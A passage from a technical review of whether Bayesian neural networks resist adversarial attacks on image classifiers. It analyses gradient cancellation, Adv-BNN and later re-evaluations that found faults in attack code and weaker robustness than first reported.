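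Taken literally, the assumption of zero loss also leaves no gradients to cancel, because a smooth loss that cannot be negative has zero slope in every direction wherever it equals zero. The argument still works if the loss is merely constant along the surface, or if one applies the argument to the network's output instead of its loss. But a very confident fixed-weight network also has tiny loss gradients at images it classifies correctly, so small gradients in a trained BNN are not enough to show that the gradients of different networks have cancelled.

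### A toy case

The following illustration has two inputs and two classes. All the data lie on the line x₂ = 0, so x₂ is like a corner pixel that is always black. Near some data point, the logit of the true class is

$$z = 2 + b\,x_2$$

On the line, the true class has probability 0.88 whatever the value of b, so the data cannot determine b. Suppose a fixed-weight network has b = 5, perhaps left over from its random starting weights. At x₂ = −0.5 the logit is −0.5, so the true class's probability falls to 0.38 and the predicted class changes.

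In a BNN, b keeps its prior distribution because the data contain no information about it. If that prior is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, each network's loss gradient on the line is −0.12b, and these gradients average to zero. At x₂ = −0.5, the logit has mean 2 and standard deviation 2.5, and the mean prediction is about 0.75. The mean prediction falls towards 0.5, but never below it, as x₂ moves further from the line in either direction.

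The individual networks remain vulnerable. At x₂ = −0.5, the 21% of networks with b above 4 are wrong, and at x₂ = 0.5, another 21% are wrong, those with b below −4. Averaging protects the mean prediction because no single change to x₂ makes both groups wrong.

However, a fixed-weight network can get the same protection from weight decay, which penalises large weights. The data do not constrain b, so the penalty shrinks it to zero. The network then gives the true class a probability of 0.88 at every value of x₂, higher than the BNN's 0.75. The toy case shows how gradients can cancel, but the protection comes from the zero mean of b, not its randomness.

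### The proof for infinitely wide networks

Bortolussi and colleagues proved the cancellation under narrower conditions. They used an older result about BNNs whose weights have independent Gaussian priors. As the number of hidden units grows without limit, such a BNN becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A covariance function K(x, x′) describes how strongly the outputs for two images vary together. After training, the mean output for an image x is a weighted sum over the training images xᵢ:

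$$m(x) = \sum_i a_i\,K(x, x_i)$$

The coefficients aᵢ do not depend on x. For a fully connected network, K depends only on the inner products x·x, x·xᵢ and xᵢ·xᵢ, where the inner product of two images is the sum of the products of their corresponding pixel values.

The proof also requires the surface to be flat, meaning a linear subspace such as a line or plane through the origin. Let v be a direction of length 1 perpendicular to the surface, and suppose the attacker moves x a distance h along v. Since v is perpendicular to every training image, x·xᵢ stays the same. Only x·x changes, and it grows by h², which has zero slope at h = 0. The mean output therefore has zero slope perpendicular to the surface at points on it. This holds for any number of training images and for ordinary Gaussian priors, whereas the 2020 argument required unlimited data and a uniform prior. With limited data, though,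 the loss can still have a slope along the surface.

The perpendicular gradient vanishes only on average. It still varies between sampled networks, and Bortolussi and colleagues stress that each of these networks may be vulnerable by itself.

They checked the result on a small regression problem with data on the line x₁ = x₂, where the perpendicular direction is known. With 16 hidden units, the average perpendicular slope was between 0.06 and 0.11 for networks trained with HMC, depending on the noise they assumed in the data, and 0.43 for a fixed-weight network. With 512 units, it was between 0.01 and 0.05 for HMC and 0.12 for the fixed-weight network. The slope along the line hardly changed with width. The gradients therefore approximately cancel in networks of ordinary size when the data really are flat. Greater width also reduced the perpendicular slope in the fixed-weight network, though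 it remained larger than in the BNNs.

Real images probably lie on a curved surface, where the proof does not hold exactly. On a circle, for instance, the direction perpendicular to the curve at the top runs along the curve at the side. Training points at the side therefore contain information about the slope in that direction, so positive and negative slopes need not be equally likely. Bortolussi and colleagues still expect the result to hold approximately, because for many covariance functions only nearby training points affect a prediction, and a small piece of a smooth surface is almost flat.

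### What a zero gradient leaves open

A zero gradient at an image means only that very small changes have almost no effect. The h² in the proof can become large, because an attack that changes every pixel slightly may move the image a long way in Euclidean distance. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, that distance can reach 0.1 × √784 = 2.8.

A change to the toy case shows that the classifier can still give a wrong answer nearby. Suppose that the logit of every sampled network also contains the term −16x₂²:

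$$z = 2 + b\,x_2 - 16\,x_2^2$$

The networks still give the same output on the line, and their gradients there still average to zero. But at x₂ = −0.5 and x₂ = 0.5 the mean logit is −2, and the mean prediction for the true class is only about 0.25. An attack that starts exactly on the line has no gradient to follow, but PGD started from a random nearby point can follow the slope away from the line. Even FGSM would succeed if the attacker averaged a finite number of networks, because the average of b would then be slightly above or below zero. FGSM would take its full step in one direction or the other, and both lead to an error.

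The theorem therefore rules out certain gradients at the original image, but adversarial examples may still exist. A white-box attacker can look for them by starting elsewhere, using a different loss or searching without gradients. Carbone and colleagues limit their claim to gradient-based attacks, but even these usually take many steps and leave the surface after the first.

With finite data, the sampled networks also disagree on the surface and make some errors there. The loss then has a gradient along the surface, pointing towards images that the networks classify less well. The argument gives no reason for this part of the gradient to cancel.

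Variational inference adds its own error. Consider a linear classifier with data on the line x₁ = x₂. The data determine the sum of its two weights but not their difference. In the exact posterior, the combination of weights perpendicular to the data line keeps its prior standard deviation, say 1. Independent Gaussians cannot represent a precise sum and an uncertain difference, so the approximation gives both weights a small variance. If the data give each weight a curvature of 99, as in the earlier single-weight example, the perpendicular standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.1. The average gradient is still zero in this linear case, but the sampled networks are almost identical.

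In a deep network, a variational posterior may also settle around one solution whose perpendicular slope isn't zero and leave out the solutions with the opposite slope. If b in the original toy case had mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5, the mean prediction at x₂ = −0.5 would be 0.38, the same as for the fixed-weight network. Carbone and colleagues hope that variational inference keeps enough of the effect to give good protection, but they cannot guarantee this or measure how close a trained network is to the ideal limit.

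They do not expect every kind of randomness to help. Bootstrapping, for example, trains each network on a different random resample of the data, which makes the networks differ mainly along the surface, while the argument requires them to differ perpendicular to it.

### Experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Carbone and colleagues first measured gradients on the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. They trained BNNs using HMC, with 32 to 512 units per layer and 5,000 to 15,000 training points. The average gradient shrank as the networks and training sets grew.

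For the image datasets, they used HMC to train a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and variational inference to train one with three hidden layers of 512 units. Both were about 95% accurate on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST the HMC network reached 89% and the variational network 92%. The HMC network had about 1.8 million weights, several times the practical limit Feng and colleagues give for HMC, so its samples may not represent the exact posterior well.

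They then computed the average loss gradient for 1,000 test images from each dataset, which gives 784,000 pixel slopes. The slopes were clearly different from zero for a single sampled network, shrank as more networks were averaged and were close to zero with 100. They shrank faster with HMC than with variational inference. This agrees with the theorem, but it is weak evidence for complete cancellation. If the gradients of the networks differ at random around a small common direction, averaging 100 of them also removes most of their length but leaves the common direction, which is the one an attacker wants.

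FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so a tiny gradient can still produce a strong attack. Carbone and colleagues recognised this and added a control that moved every pixel up or down by ε at random. They attacked 500 images at ε = 0.1, averaging each gradient over 250 sampled networks and running PGD for 15 steps. The table gives the accuracy after the attacks.

| Dataset and method | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
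|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random changes caused more errors than either gradient attack. Carbone and colleagues concluded that the gradients had vanished and that this made FGSM and PGD ineffective. But the random changes stay within the same limit, so they also count as attacks. On MNIST, they made the HMC network misclassify 75 of the 500 images, while PGD made it misclassify 15. Based on the 2020 results alone, the robust accuracy of this network was therefore at most 85.0%.

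The table also shows two of the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues had listed two years earlier. Random search found errors that the gradient attacks missed, and FGSM was more effective than PGD in three of the four rows, although PGD takes many more steps. Either cancelling gradients or a fault in the attack could produce this pattern.

Another experiment covered more than 1,000 BNNs of different sizes and settings. It measured robustness by the largest change in any class probability under FGSM, averaged over the test images. Among networks trained with HMC, the more accurate ones were also more robust. More accurate variational networks tended to be less robust, as is also true of fixed-weight networks. Bortolussi and colleagues suggest that variational inference often makes the posterior too narrow, so that the BNN behaves much like a fixed-weight network. If they are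 right, the HMC experiments provide little evidence about the kind of BNN that is practical for large image classifiers.

Bortolussi and colleagues added ZOO, a gradient-free attack that estimates each slope by changing the input slightly and comparing the outputs. ZOO changed the predictions of HMC networks least and those of fixed-weight networks most, with variational networks in between. The size of the advantage is unclear because they chose a different ε for each of the three kinds of network. ZOO can also fail for numerical reasons. If a network's stored probability is exactly 1 and stays at 1 after a small change to a pixel, the estimated slope is zero, however close the nearest adversarial example is.

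### Three faults in the attack code

Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind these experiments. One problem they found was that it averaged gradients instead of taking the gradient of the mean prediction's loss. At an image where all the sampled networks give the same probabilities, the two gradients have the same direction, so under the theorem's premises the choice between them can matter only after the attack's first step.

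A more serious problem was numerical saturation. The networks were so confident, and their logits so large, that rounding made the computed gradient exactly zero for a large fraction of the images.

Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while computing the attack. For example, if the true class leads by 300 in a two-class network, the lead becomes 3, and the factor 1 − p in the slope becomes 0.047 instead of zero. For a single network, the division changes neither the predicted class nor the direction in which each logit increases. They then tested the altered images on the original network without the division, so the division strengthened the attack without weakening the classifier.

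The code also applied the softmax function twice. Softmax turns a list of logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Standard attack software was written for fixed-weight networks, which usually output logits, so its loss function includes a softmax. A BNN has to average probabilities, so it applies softmax to each sampled network's output before averaging. The software then treats the averaged probabilities as logits and applies softmax again.

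With ten classes, the loss that the attack sees becomes

$$L = -p_y + \log \sum_{k=1}^{10} e^{p_k}$$

where p_y is the probability of the true class. If the network is certain and right, this is −1 + log(e + 9), or about 1.46. If it is certain and wrong, the loss is log(e + 9), or about 2.46. The correct loss would run from zero to infinity. In effect, the attack treats a prediction made with complete certainty as one with a probability of only 23%.

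Feng and colleagues say that this weakens the attack, and they found the same mistake in every earlier implementation they examined. The fix is to take the logarithm of the averaged probability directly. They do not report how much each fault contributed to the original results. For a confident and correct network, the extra softmax shrinks the gradient with respect to the logits by only about 15% and hardly changes its direction. Since FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the gradient, saturation probably weakened the original attack more than the extra softmax did. If the original gradient measurements used the same loss, the same numerical problem could also have made the gradients look smaller than they were, but Feng and colleagues did not repeat those measurements.

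### The corrected attack and the revised figures

After these corrections, Feng and colleagues attacked the MNIST networks with FGSM and with 40 steps of mean-prediction PGD. They used ε = 0.3, the usual limit for MNIST, while Carbone and colleagues report ε = 0.1 for their experiment. The fall in accuracy therefore reflects both a better attack and a limit three times as large.

The journal version of the follow-up paper, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2025), also has new figures. They give the share of test images on which the attack failed, for networks with a single hidden layer of 512 units attacked at ε = 0.1 using gradients averaged over 50 sampled networks. The table compares all three sets of results for MNIST.

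| Network | Test | ε | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | Carbone and colleagues | 0.1 | – | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| HMC | Bortolussi and colleagues | 0.1 | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% |
| HMC | Feng and colleagues | 0.3 | 95.89% | 11.62% | 2.19% |
| Variational | Carbone and colleagues | 0.1 | – | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Variational | Bortolussi and colleagues | 0.1 | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% |
| Variational | Feng and colleagues | 0.3 | 97.35% | 51.45% | 0.07% |
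| Fixed-weight | Bortolussi and colleagues | 0.1 | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% |

The larger limit alone cannot explain the low accuracies in the re-test. Even if random changes destroyed all the information in an image, accuracy would stay near 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Accuracies of 2.19% and 0.07% are far lower, so the attack must have found directions that reliably lead to wrong answers. The gradients of the mean prediction therefore did not cancel in these networks, or at least not along the whole path that PGD followed. PGD was again stronger than FGSM, as expected when the gradients are informative.

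The variational network kept 51.45% accuracy under FGSM, but PGD reduced it to almost zero. An evaluation that used only FGSM, a one-step attack, would have made this network look moderately robust and ranked it well above the HMC network, which had 11.62% accuracy under FGSM.

Bortolussi and colleagues' new figures for variational networks are much lower than the 2020 figures, even at the same ε. BNNs still did better than a fixed-weight network, which the 2020 table did not include. On Fashion-MNIST, at ε = 0.05, PGD failed on 58.1% of images for the variational network and 41.0% for the fixed-weight network. But the attack still used averaged gradients, which are weaker against a mean prediction, and this may explain part of the gap. The HMC network also had lower accuracy on clean MNIST images, 91.4% against 98.4%.

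The journal accepted this article in March 2024, before Feng and colleagues posted their re-test, so it is not a reply to their criticism. The disagreement is also narrower than it looks from the figures. Feng and colleagues accept the analysis of the infinite limit but think it does not explain what happens in trained networks. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only infinitely wide networks and exact posteriors.

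The re-test leaves uncertain how much of the protection reported against smaller changes would survive, because it gives no corrected result for the original networks at ε = 0.1. Other evidence suggests that the advantage over fixed-weight networks would be small. Feng and colleagues cite a 2021 thesis by Blaas that compared a BNN trained with HMC to a fixed-weight network on both datasets and found no difference in robustness. In their own benchmark, BNNs also had no marked advantage at smaller values of ε.

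## Adv-BNN: variational weights combined with adversarial training

Random weights might add to the protection that adversarial training provides, even if they give a classifier little protection by themselves. Liu and colleagues tested this with Adv-BNN, a variational BNN trained on attacked images. On CIFAR-10 they reported 45.4% robust accuracy at ε = 0.035, compared with 31.1% for an adversarially trained fixed-weight network. In 2019, Zimmermann repeated one of their experiments with averaged gradients and a better-tuned fixed-weight network, and the advantage disappeared.

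Adv-BNN developed from Random Self-Ensemble (RSE), an earlier defence by some of the same researchers. RSE adds Gaussian noise to the inputs of a network's layers, and the designer sets the amount of noise by hand. Liu and colleagues thought adding noise blindly to every layer was not the best use of randomness. Adv-BNN instead puts the noise in the weights, and training sets the amount for each weight.

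### The adversarial evidence lower bound

Adv-BNN keeps the independent Gaussian weights and the KL penalty of ordinary variational inference. It changes only the data term of the evidence lower bound, in which the worst permitted version of each training image takes the place of the original:

$$\max_{\mu,\sigma}\; \sum_{i}\,\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i+\delta_i, w)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

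The attacker can leave the image unchanged, so the minimum is never higher than the value for the original image. The whole expression is therefore at most the ordinary bound, which is itself at most log p(D), and Liu and colleagues describe it as an even looser lower bound on the evidence. The gap between the ordinary bound and log p(D) is exactly the distance from q to the posterior. The gap for the new bound also includes the amount by which the attacks lower it. Raising the new bound may reduce either part of this gap, so later researchers objected that the method is no longer Bayesian inference.

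The order of the minimum and the average in Adv-BNN's objective determines how much the attacker can exploit. Suppose q contains two equally likely networks, and one change to an image fools only the first and another fools only the second. An attacker who knew which network came next could always succeed. In Adv-BNN's objective, as in the white-box threat model for a BNN, the attacker must choose one change for the whole distribution, so either change fools only half of the networks.

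Training alternates between the attack and the weight update, as in ordinary adversarial training. For each batch of images, the trainer runs ten steps of PGD, drawing new weights at each step, then draws another set and takes a Bayes by Backprop step on the attacked images. This requires about as many passes through the network as training with fixed weights, and Liu and colleagues report little increase in total training time.

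The loss for N training images is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i \mid x_i^{\text{adv}}, w) + \frac{\alpha}{N}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

where α is the factor, at most 1, that weakens the penalty. Liu and colleagues used α = 1 on CIFAR-10, with a prior standard deviation of 0.05. On their other two datasets they used α = 1/50 and a prior standard deviation of 0.15.

These settings give different amounts of noise. With a prior standard deviation of s, the single-weight calculation used earlier gives a best variance of 1/(h/α + 1/s²), where h is the curvature of the summed training loss. A weight that has no effect on the loss keeps the prior's standard deviation, which is 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on the other datasets. A weight with h = 99 would have a standard deviation of 0.045 under the CIFAR-10 settings and 0.014 under the others. Adv-BNN's results on one dataset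 may therefore be weak evidence of how it performs on another.

Adv-BNN classifies an image by averaging the class probabilities of 10 to 20 sampled networks. Liu and colleagues chose this number after varying it on ImageNet-143, where sampling more networks hardly changed the accuracy on clean images or on images attacked at ε = 0.01 and 0.02.

### Loss gradients on training and test images

Liu and colleagues justify the combination by what adversarial training does to the loss gradient. Under the linear approximation behind FGSM, the worst permitted change raises the loss on an image to roughly

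$$L(w, x, y) + \varepsilon \sum_j \left|\frac{\partial L(w,x,y)}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

Adversarial training minimises this quantity, so it is approximately ordinary training with a penalty on large slopes. The penalty applies only at the training images. Earlier work by two of the researchers found that, on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduces the slopes at the training images but leaves them very large at test images.

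An example with made-up slopes shows how much this can matter. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network gives the true class a probability of 0.9, a loss of about 0.1, on both a training image and a test image. The average absolute slope of the loss over the 3,072 colour values is 0.001 for the training image and 0.01 for the test image. At ε = 8/256, the worst change adds about 0.1 to the training image's loss and 0.96 to the test image's loss. The probability of the true class falls to about 0.82 for the training image and 0.35 for the test image.

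Random weights might narrow this gap. The researchers had previously shown that RSE's noise acts as a penalty on large slopes, and noise in the weights makes it harder for a network to fit the training images by relying on a precise combination of weight values. They acknowledge that it isn't obvious whether two methods that both control the slopes should work better together than either does alone. Their experiments measured accuracy under attack, not the slopes at test images, so a better result for Adv-BNN would not confirm that random weights narrow the gap.

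### Accuracy under single-sample PGD

Liu and colleagues compared Adv-BNN with adversarially trained fixed-weight networks on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and ImageNet-143. STL-10 has ten classes, with 5,000 training images and 8,000 test images of 96 × 96 pixels. ImageNet-143 is a 143-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, with 18,073 training images and 7,105 test images of 64 × 64 pixels. The researchers used VGG, a standard design for image networks, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-143, and a smaller network on STL-10.

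The attack was single-sample PGD with 20 steps. During training, ε was 8/256 (about 0.031) on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and 0.01 on ImageNet-143. The table gives accuracy on clean images and at three of the four reported attack sizes for each dataset.

| Dataset | Network | Clean | Smallest ε | Middle ε | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.015, 0.035, 0.07) | Fixed-weight | 80.3% | 58.3% | 31.1% | 10.3% |
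| | Adv-BNN | 79.7% | 68.7% | 45.4% | 18.6% |
| STL-10 (ε = 0.015, 0.035, 0.07) | Fixed-weight | 63.2% | 46.7% | 27.4% | 7.0% |
| | Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 51.8% | 37.6% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet-143 (ε = 0.004, 0.01, 0.02) | Fixed-weight | 48.7% | 37.6% | 23.0% | 7.5% |
| | Adv-BNN | 47.3% | 43.8% | 39.3% | 24.6% |

Adv-BNN was more robust in every comparison, by 5 to 17 points, and lost 0.6 to 3.3 points on clean images. On ImageNet-143 at ε = 0.01, the attack lowered the fixed-weight network's accuracy by 26 points and Adv-BNN's by 8. Liu and colleagues presented the method at ICLR in 2019 as the new state of the art under strong attacks.

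The Adv-BNN paper argued that an attack could handle the network's randomness by drawing new weights at each step, because the noise would cancel over many steps. It tested whether 20 steps were enough by running the attack for up to 1,000, and accuracy hardly changed.

However, that check cannot detect the main weakness of single-sample PGD. Suppose the limit ε is four step sizes, so that each colour value can take nine positions, and the mean slope stays the same. With the noise level from the earlier PGD example, one sampled network gives the right sign 63% of the time. The colour value then keeps moving back and forth, and it settles at an average of 66% of the way to the harmful limit, however many more steps the attacker takes. If the attacker averages ten networks at each step, the sign is right 85% of the time and the value averages 95% of the way there. Accuracy can therefore level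 off after 20 steps even though a better attack exists within the same limit.

### Variational weights without adversarial training

Liu and colleagues also trained variational BNNs on clean images only. These networks were no more robust to the same PGD attack than undefended fixed-weight networks, which led Liu and colleagues to conclude that a BNN by itself "has no defense functionality". Single-sample PGD tends to overestimate the robustness of a random network, so a better attack could only have lowered the BNN's measured robustness.

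They reached a similar result with transfer attacks from a source network A to a target network B. They measured the success of the transfer by

$$\rho_{A \to B} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy of } B - \text{accuracy of } B \text{ on images made with } A}{\text{clean accuracy of } B - \text{accuracy of } B \text{ on images made with } B}$$

ρ is 1 when images made with A reduce B's accuracy as much as a direct attack on B does, and 0 when they don't reduce it at all. Between the undefended fixed-weight network and the BNN, ρ was about 0.85 in both directions. For example, if a direct attack reduced the BNN's accuracy from 90% to 10%, images made with the fixed-weight network would reduce it to about 22%.

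This is strong evidence against the claim that random weights alone protect a network. The attacker used ordinary gradients from a fixed-weight network and no information about the BNN's weights, so noise in the BNN's gradients could not have hindered the attack. Many of the same adversarial images must also have fooled both networks. Carbone and colleagues later claimed the opposite, based on simpler images, and Feng and colleagues rejected that claim.

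Attacks transferred less successfully among RSE, Adv-BNN and the adversarially trained fixed-weight network, with ρ at about 0.5 to 0.6. Values above 1 would have suggested gradient masking, but their absence does not rule it out, because images made with another network may transfer badly for unrelated reasons.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the random weights contributed nothing without adversarial training, so any benefit must come from an interaction between the two, such as the smaller slopes at test images that they had hoped for. Before the experiments, they had written that a significant improvement would show that randomness and adversarial training contribute independently to the defence, but an interaction fits their results better.

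### Averaged gradients and a retuned baseline on STL-10

Zimmermann used the code and trained models that Liu and colleagues had released to reproduce their STL-10 results for Adv-BNN. He then replaced single-sample PGD with averaged-gradient PGD. Both attacks ran for 150 steps, and running them longer had no effect. Each BNN prediction was an average over 40 sampled networks. He also adjusted the adversarial training settings for the fixed-weight network and trained another Adv-BNN on images from the averaged-gradient attack.

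The table compares his results with the original fixed-weight network, which Liu and colleagues had attacked for 20 steps. Fixed-weight networks need only one version of PGD.

| Network | Clean | ε = 0.035, single-sample | ε = 0.035, averaged | ε = 0.07, single-sample | ε = 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-weight, original | 63.2% | 27.4% | – | 7.0% | – |
| Fixed-weight, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
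| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, retrained | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

Liu and colleagues reported a 10.2-point advantage for Adv-BNN at ε = 0.035. Averaging the gradients in the attack removed 7.3 points of this, and retuning the fixed-weight network removed another 3.2, leaving Adv-BNN 0.3 points behind. At ε = 0.07, the same two changes turned a 14.1-point advantage into a 2.2-point deficit. Most of the reported gain therefore came from an attack that was too weak, and a smaller part from a baseline that could have been tuned better.

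The retuned network was less accurate on clean images, falling from 63.2% to 53.9%. Adv-BNN had almost the same robust accuracy at ε = 0.035 but classified 59.9% of clean images correctly, so it balanced the two better at that attack size. At the same clean accuracy as Adv-BNN, linear interpolation between the two fixed-weight networks gives a robust accuracy of about 28.5% at ε = 0.035 and 8.4% at ε = 0.07, compared with Adv-BNN's 30.3% and 8.6%. Two fixed-weight networks are too few to establish the real trade-off, but the comparison suggests that Adv-BNN may add about two points at the smaller ε and almost none at the larger.

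Retraining gave Adv-BNN its best results under the stronger attack, 31.2% at ε = 0.035 and 13.4% at ε = 0.07, at nearly the same clean accuracy as the retuned fixed-weight network. Its lead of 0.6 points at ε = 0.035 is too small to mean much, since the difference between two networks of this accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points on 8,000 test images. The lead of 2.6 points at ε = 0.07 is too large for the choice of test images to explain. But Zimmermann reports no spread over repeated training runs, and he allows that the small advantage may come only from the choice of hyperparameters.

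Single-sample PGD also overstated robustness the most for the retrained network. At ε = 0.07, the network had 31.2% accuracy under that attack, ten points more than the original Adv-BNN, but its accuracy was 17.8 points lower when the attack used averaged gradients. Even the accuracies under averaged gradients may be too high, because Zimmermann did not use the stronger mean-prediction PGD.

Zimmermann found no strong evidence that adversarially trained BNNs are more robust than fixed-weight networks. He tested only STL-10, because faults in the published code prevented him from repeating the experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-143. In *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022) later used the stronger attack, with averaged gradients, on their own BNNs. They argued that Adv-BNN's Gaussian posterior limits the method because all its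 samples lie close to a single solution.

### Averaged gradients on CIFAR-10

*Learn2Perturb* (Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues, 2020) compared Adv-BNN on CIFAR-10 with its own defence, which adds learned noise to layer outputs. With ResNet-V2(18), which has about 11 million parameters, Adv-BNN had 53.6% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255, against 43.9% for an adversarially trained fixed-weight network. Its clean accuracy was 82.2%, about three points below the fixed-weight network's. When the attack averaged the gradient over 80 random draws at each step, Adv-BNN's accuracy was 51.2%. If this was the same network, averaging removed only 2.4 points of its almost ten-point advantage.

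This is the best evidence that Adv-BNN improves on adversarial training alone, and it comes from researchers with no reason to favour the method. The CIFAR-10 settings may explain why averaging mattered less there than on STL-10. If Jeddi and colleagues kept the original prior standard deviation of 0.05, the weights had little noise for the attacker to average away.

But the attack had only seven steps, and the fixed-weight network was not retuned, although retuning had helped on STL-10. The results also varied a lot with the design of the network. In a small ResNet with about 270,000 parameters, Adv-BNN was 6 points more accurate than the fixed-weight version under PGD but 18 points less accurate on clean images. When Jeddi and colleagues made that network one and a half times as wide, Adv-BNN's accuracy under PGD fell from 45% to 28%, and at twice the original width it rose to 53%. They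 concluded that the Bayesian approach needs careful design for each architecture. Some of the figures are also unreliable, since their table lists exactly 54.62% under PGD for six combinations of network and defence.

Jeddi and colleagues reported that none of the defences they compared, including Adv-BNN, relied on gradient masking. A later attack casts doubt on this for their own method, Learn2Perturb. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) describes a version of PGD that smooths out small irregularities in the loss before following its slope. It consistently lowered accuracy further than ordinary PGD on four defences that use random noise, including Learn2Perturb. Adv-BNN was not among them, so its accuracy under this attack is unknown.

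Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zimmermann reported the accuracy of Adv-BNN with every weight set to its mean. This test would separate two possible benefits of the noise, which might lead to better mean weights during training and might hinder the attacker during prediction. If the fixed network were just as robust, the defender could train with random weights and then discard the randomness. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends such a test for every random defence, after finding that randomness is often unnecessary for robustness. Randomness can even help an attacker who can try repeatedly. If an attacked image has a 10% chance of fooling the classifier at each draw of the weights, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

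## The 2021 comparisons of variational and fixed-weight networks

In 2021, two studies reported that variational BNNs kept more accuracy under attack than fixed-weight networks, even without adversarial training. Uchendu and colleagues compared six networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of aircraft, and also found that a BNN with adversarial training usually did better than its fixed-weight counterpart. *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, by Pang, Cheng and colleagues, used traffic signs and satellite images.

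Both studies give weaker evidence than their conclusions suggest. In the first, even undefended fixed-weight networks kept some of their accuracy under the attacks on CIFAR-10, so the attacks were probably weak. In the second, the researchers computed every attacked image on a fixed-weight network, so they never attacked the BNNs directly.

### Six networks and two datasets

Uchendu and colleagues reasoned that a network with a single value for each weight tends to be overconfident, which makes it easy to fool. They expected a BNN to estimate its uncertainty better and therefore to resist attacks. They also expected the design of the network to matter. They chose DenseNet121, in which each layer of a block receives the outputs of all earlier layers in that block, whereas Liu and colleagues had used VGG for Adv-BNN. They replaced DenseNet121's convolutional and normalisation layers with variational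 versions and called the result BNN-DenseNet. BDAV is the same BNN with adversarial training.

| Network | Design | Weights | Adversarial training | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | VGG16 | Fixed | No | Adam |
| BayesianVGG | VGG16 | Variational | No | SGD |
| DenseNet | DenseNet121 | Fixed | No | Adam |
| BNN-DenseNet | DenseNet121 | Variational | No | Adam |
| Adv-DenseNet | DenseNet121 | Fixed | Yes | Adam |
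| BDAV | DenseNet121 | Variational | Yes | Adam |

The networks were not all trained with the same optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. BayesianVGG uses Liu and colleagues' code and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), while the others use Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Uchendu and colleagues report that Adam had a positive effect, so a difference between VGG and BayesianVGG could come from the optimiser instead of the random weights. Comparing DenseNet with BNN-DenseNet, and Adv-DenseNet with BDAV, is fairer because all four use Adam.

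The second dataset, FGVC-Aircraft, has 10,000 photographs, which the researchers used at 224 × 224 pixels. Its labels give the aircraft's model (100 classes), family (70) or manufacturer (30), and the researchers used the manufacturer labels. Each image has 150,528 colour values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. An attack with the same ε can therefore do more damage, according to the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues.

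It is unclear how much randomness the BNNs contained. Uchendu and colleagues give 0.15 as both the mean and the variance for BNN-DenseNet and BayesianVGG, but their description of the method uses a Gaussian with mean 0. They built BNN-DenseNet with torchbnn, a package of variational network layers that takes a prior mean and a prior sigma as settings, so the 0.15 they call a variance is probably a standard deviation. That is three times the value Liu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. If the prior mean was 0.15, the KL penalty pulled every weight towards 0.15 instead of the usual zero.

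For BDAV, Uchendu and colleagues multiplied the KL penalty by 0.1, but they do not say whether they first divided it by the number of images or weights. The single-weight calculation shows how much this division matters for a weight with curvature h = 99 and a prior standard deviation of 0.15, assuming that the cross-entropy is averaged over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

- If the penalty is the KL divergence divided by 50,000, the weight's best standard deviation is about 0.03.
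- If it is the undivided KL divergence, the penalty overwhelms the data and the standard deviation stays at 0.15.
- If it is an average over the network's roughly seven million weights, the standard deviation is about 0.003, and the BNN is almost a fixed-weight network.

### The five attacks

The researchers trained BDAV and Adv-DenseNet on images from ten-step PGD at ε = 0.03. They then tested all six networks with five attacks.

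| Attack | Radius | Steps | Samples per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ FGSM | 0 to 0.07 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ PGD | 0 to 0.07 | 10 and 40 | 1 |
| ℓ2 PGD | 0 to 4 | 10 and 40 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ FGSM with EOT | 0 to 0.07 | 1 | 30 |
| ℓ∞ PGD with EOT | 0 to 0.07 | 40 | 30 |

They also ran ℓ∞ PGD at ε = 0.03 for 10 to 100 steps. The single sample in the first three rows is an assumption, since the description of these attacks doesn't mention averaging.

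The ℓ2 attacks limit the Euclidean length of the whole change. The same range of ℓ2 radii allows a much smaller change per colour value on the aircraft images than on CIFAR-10. A change of length 4 spread evenly over the image moves each value by 0.072 on CIFAR-10, which is close to the largest ℓ∞ radius, and by only 0.010 on the aircraft images.

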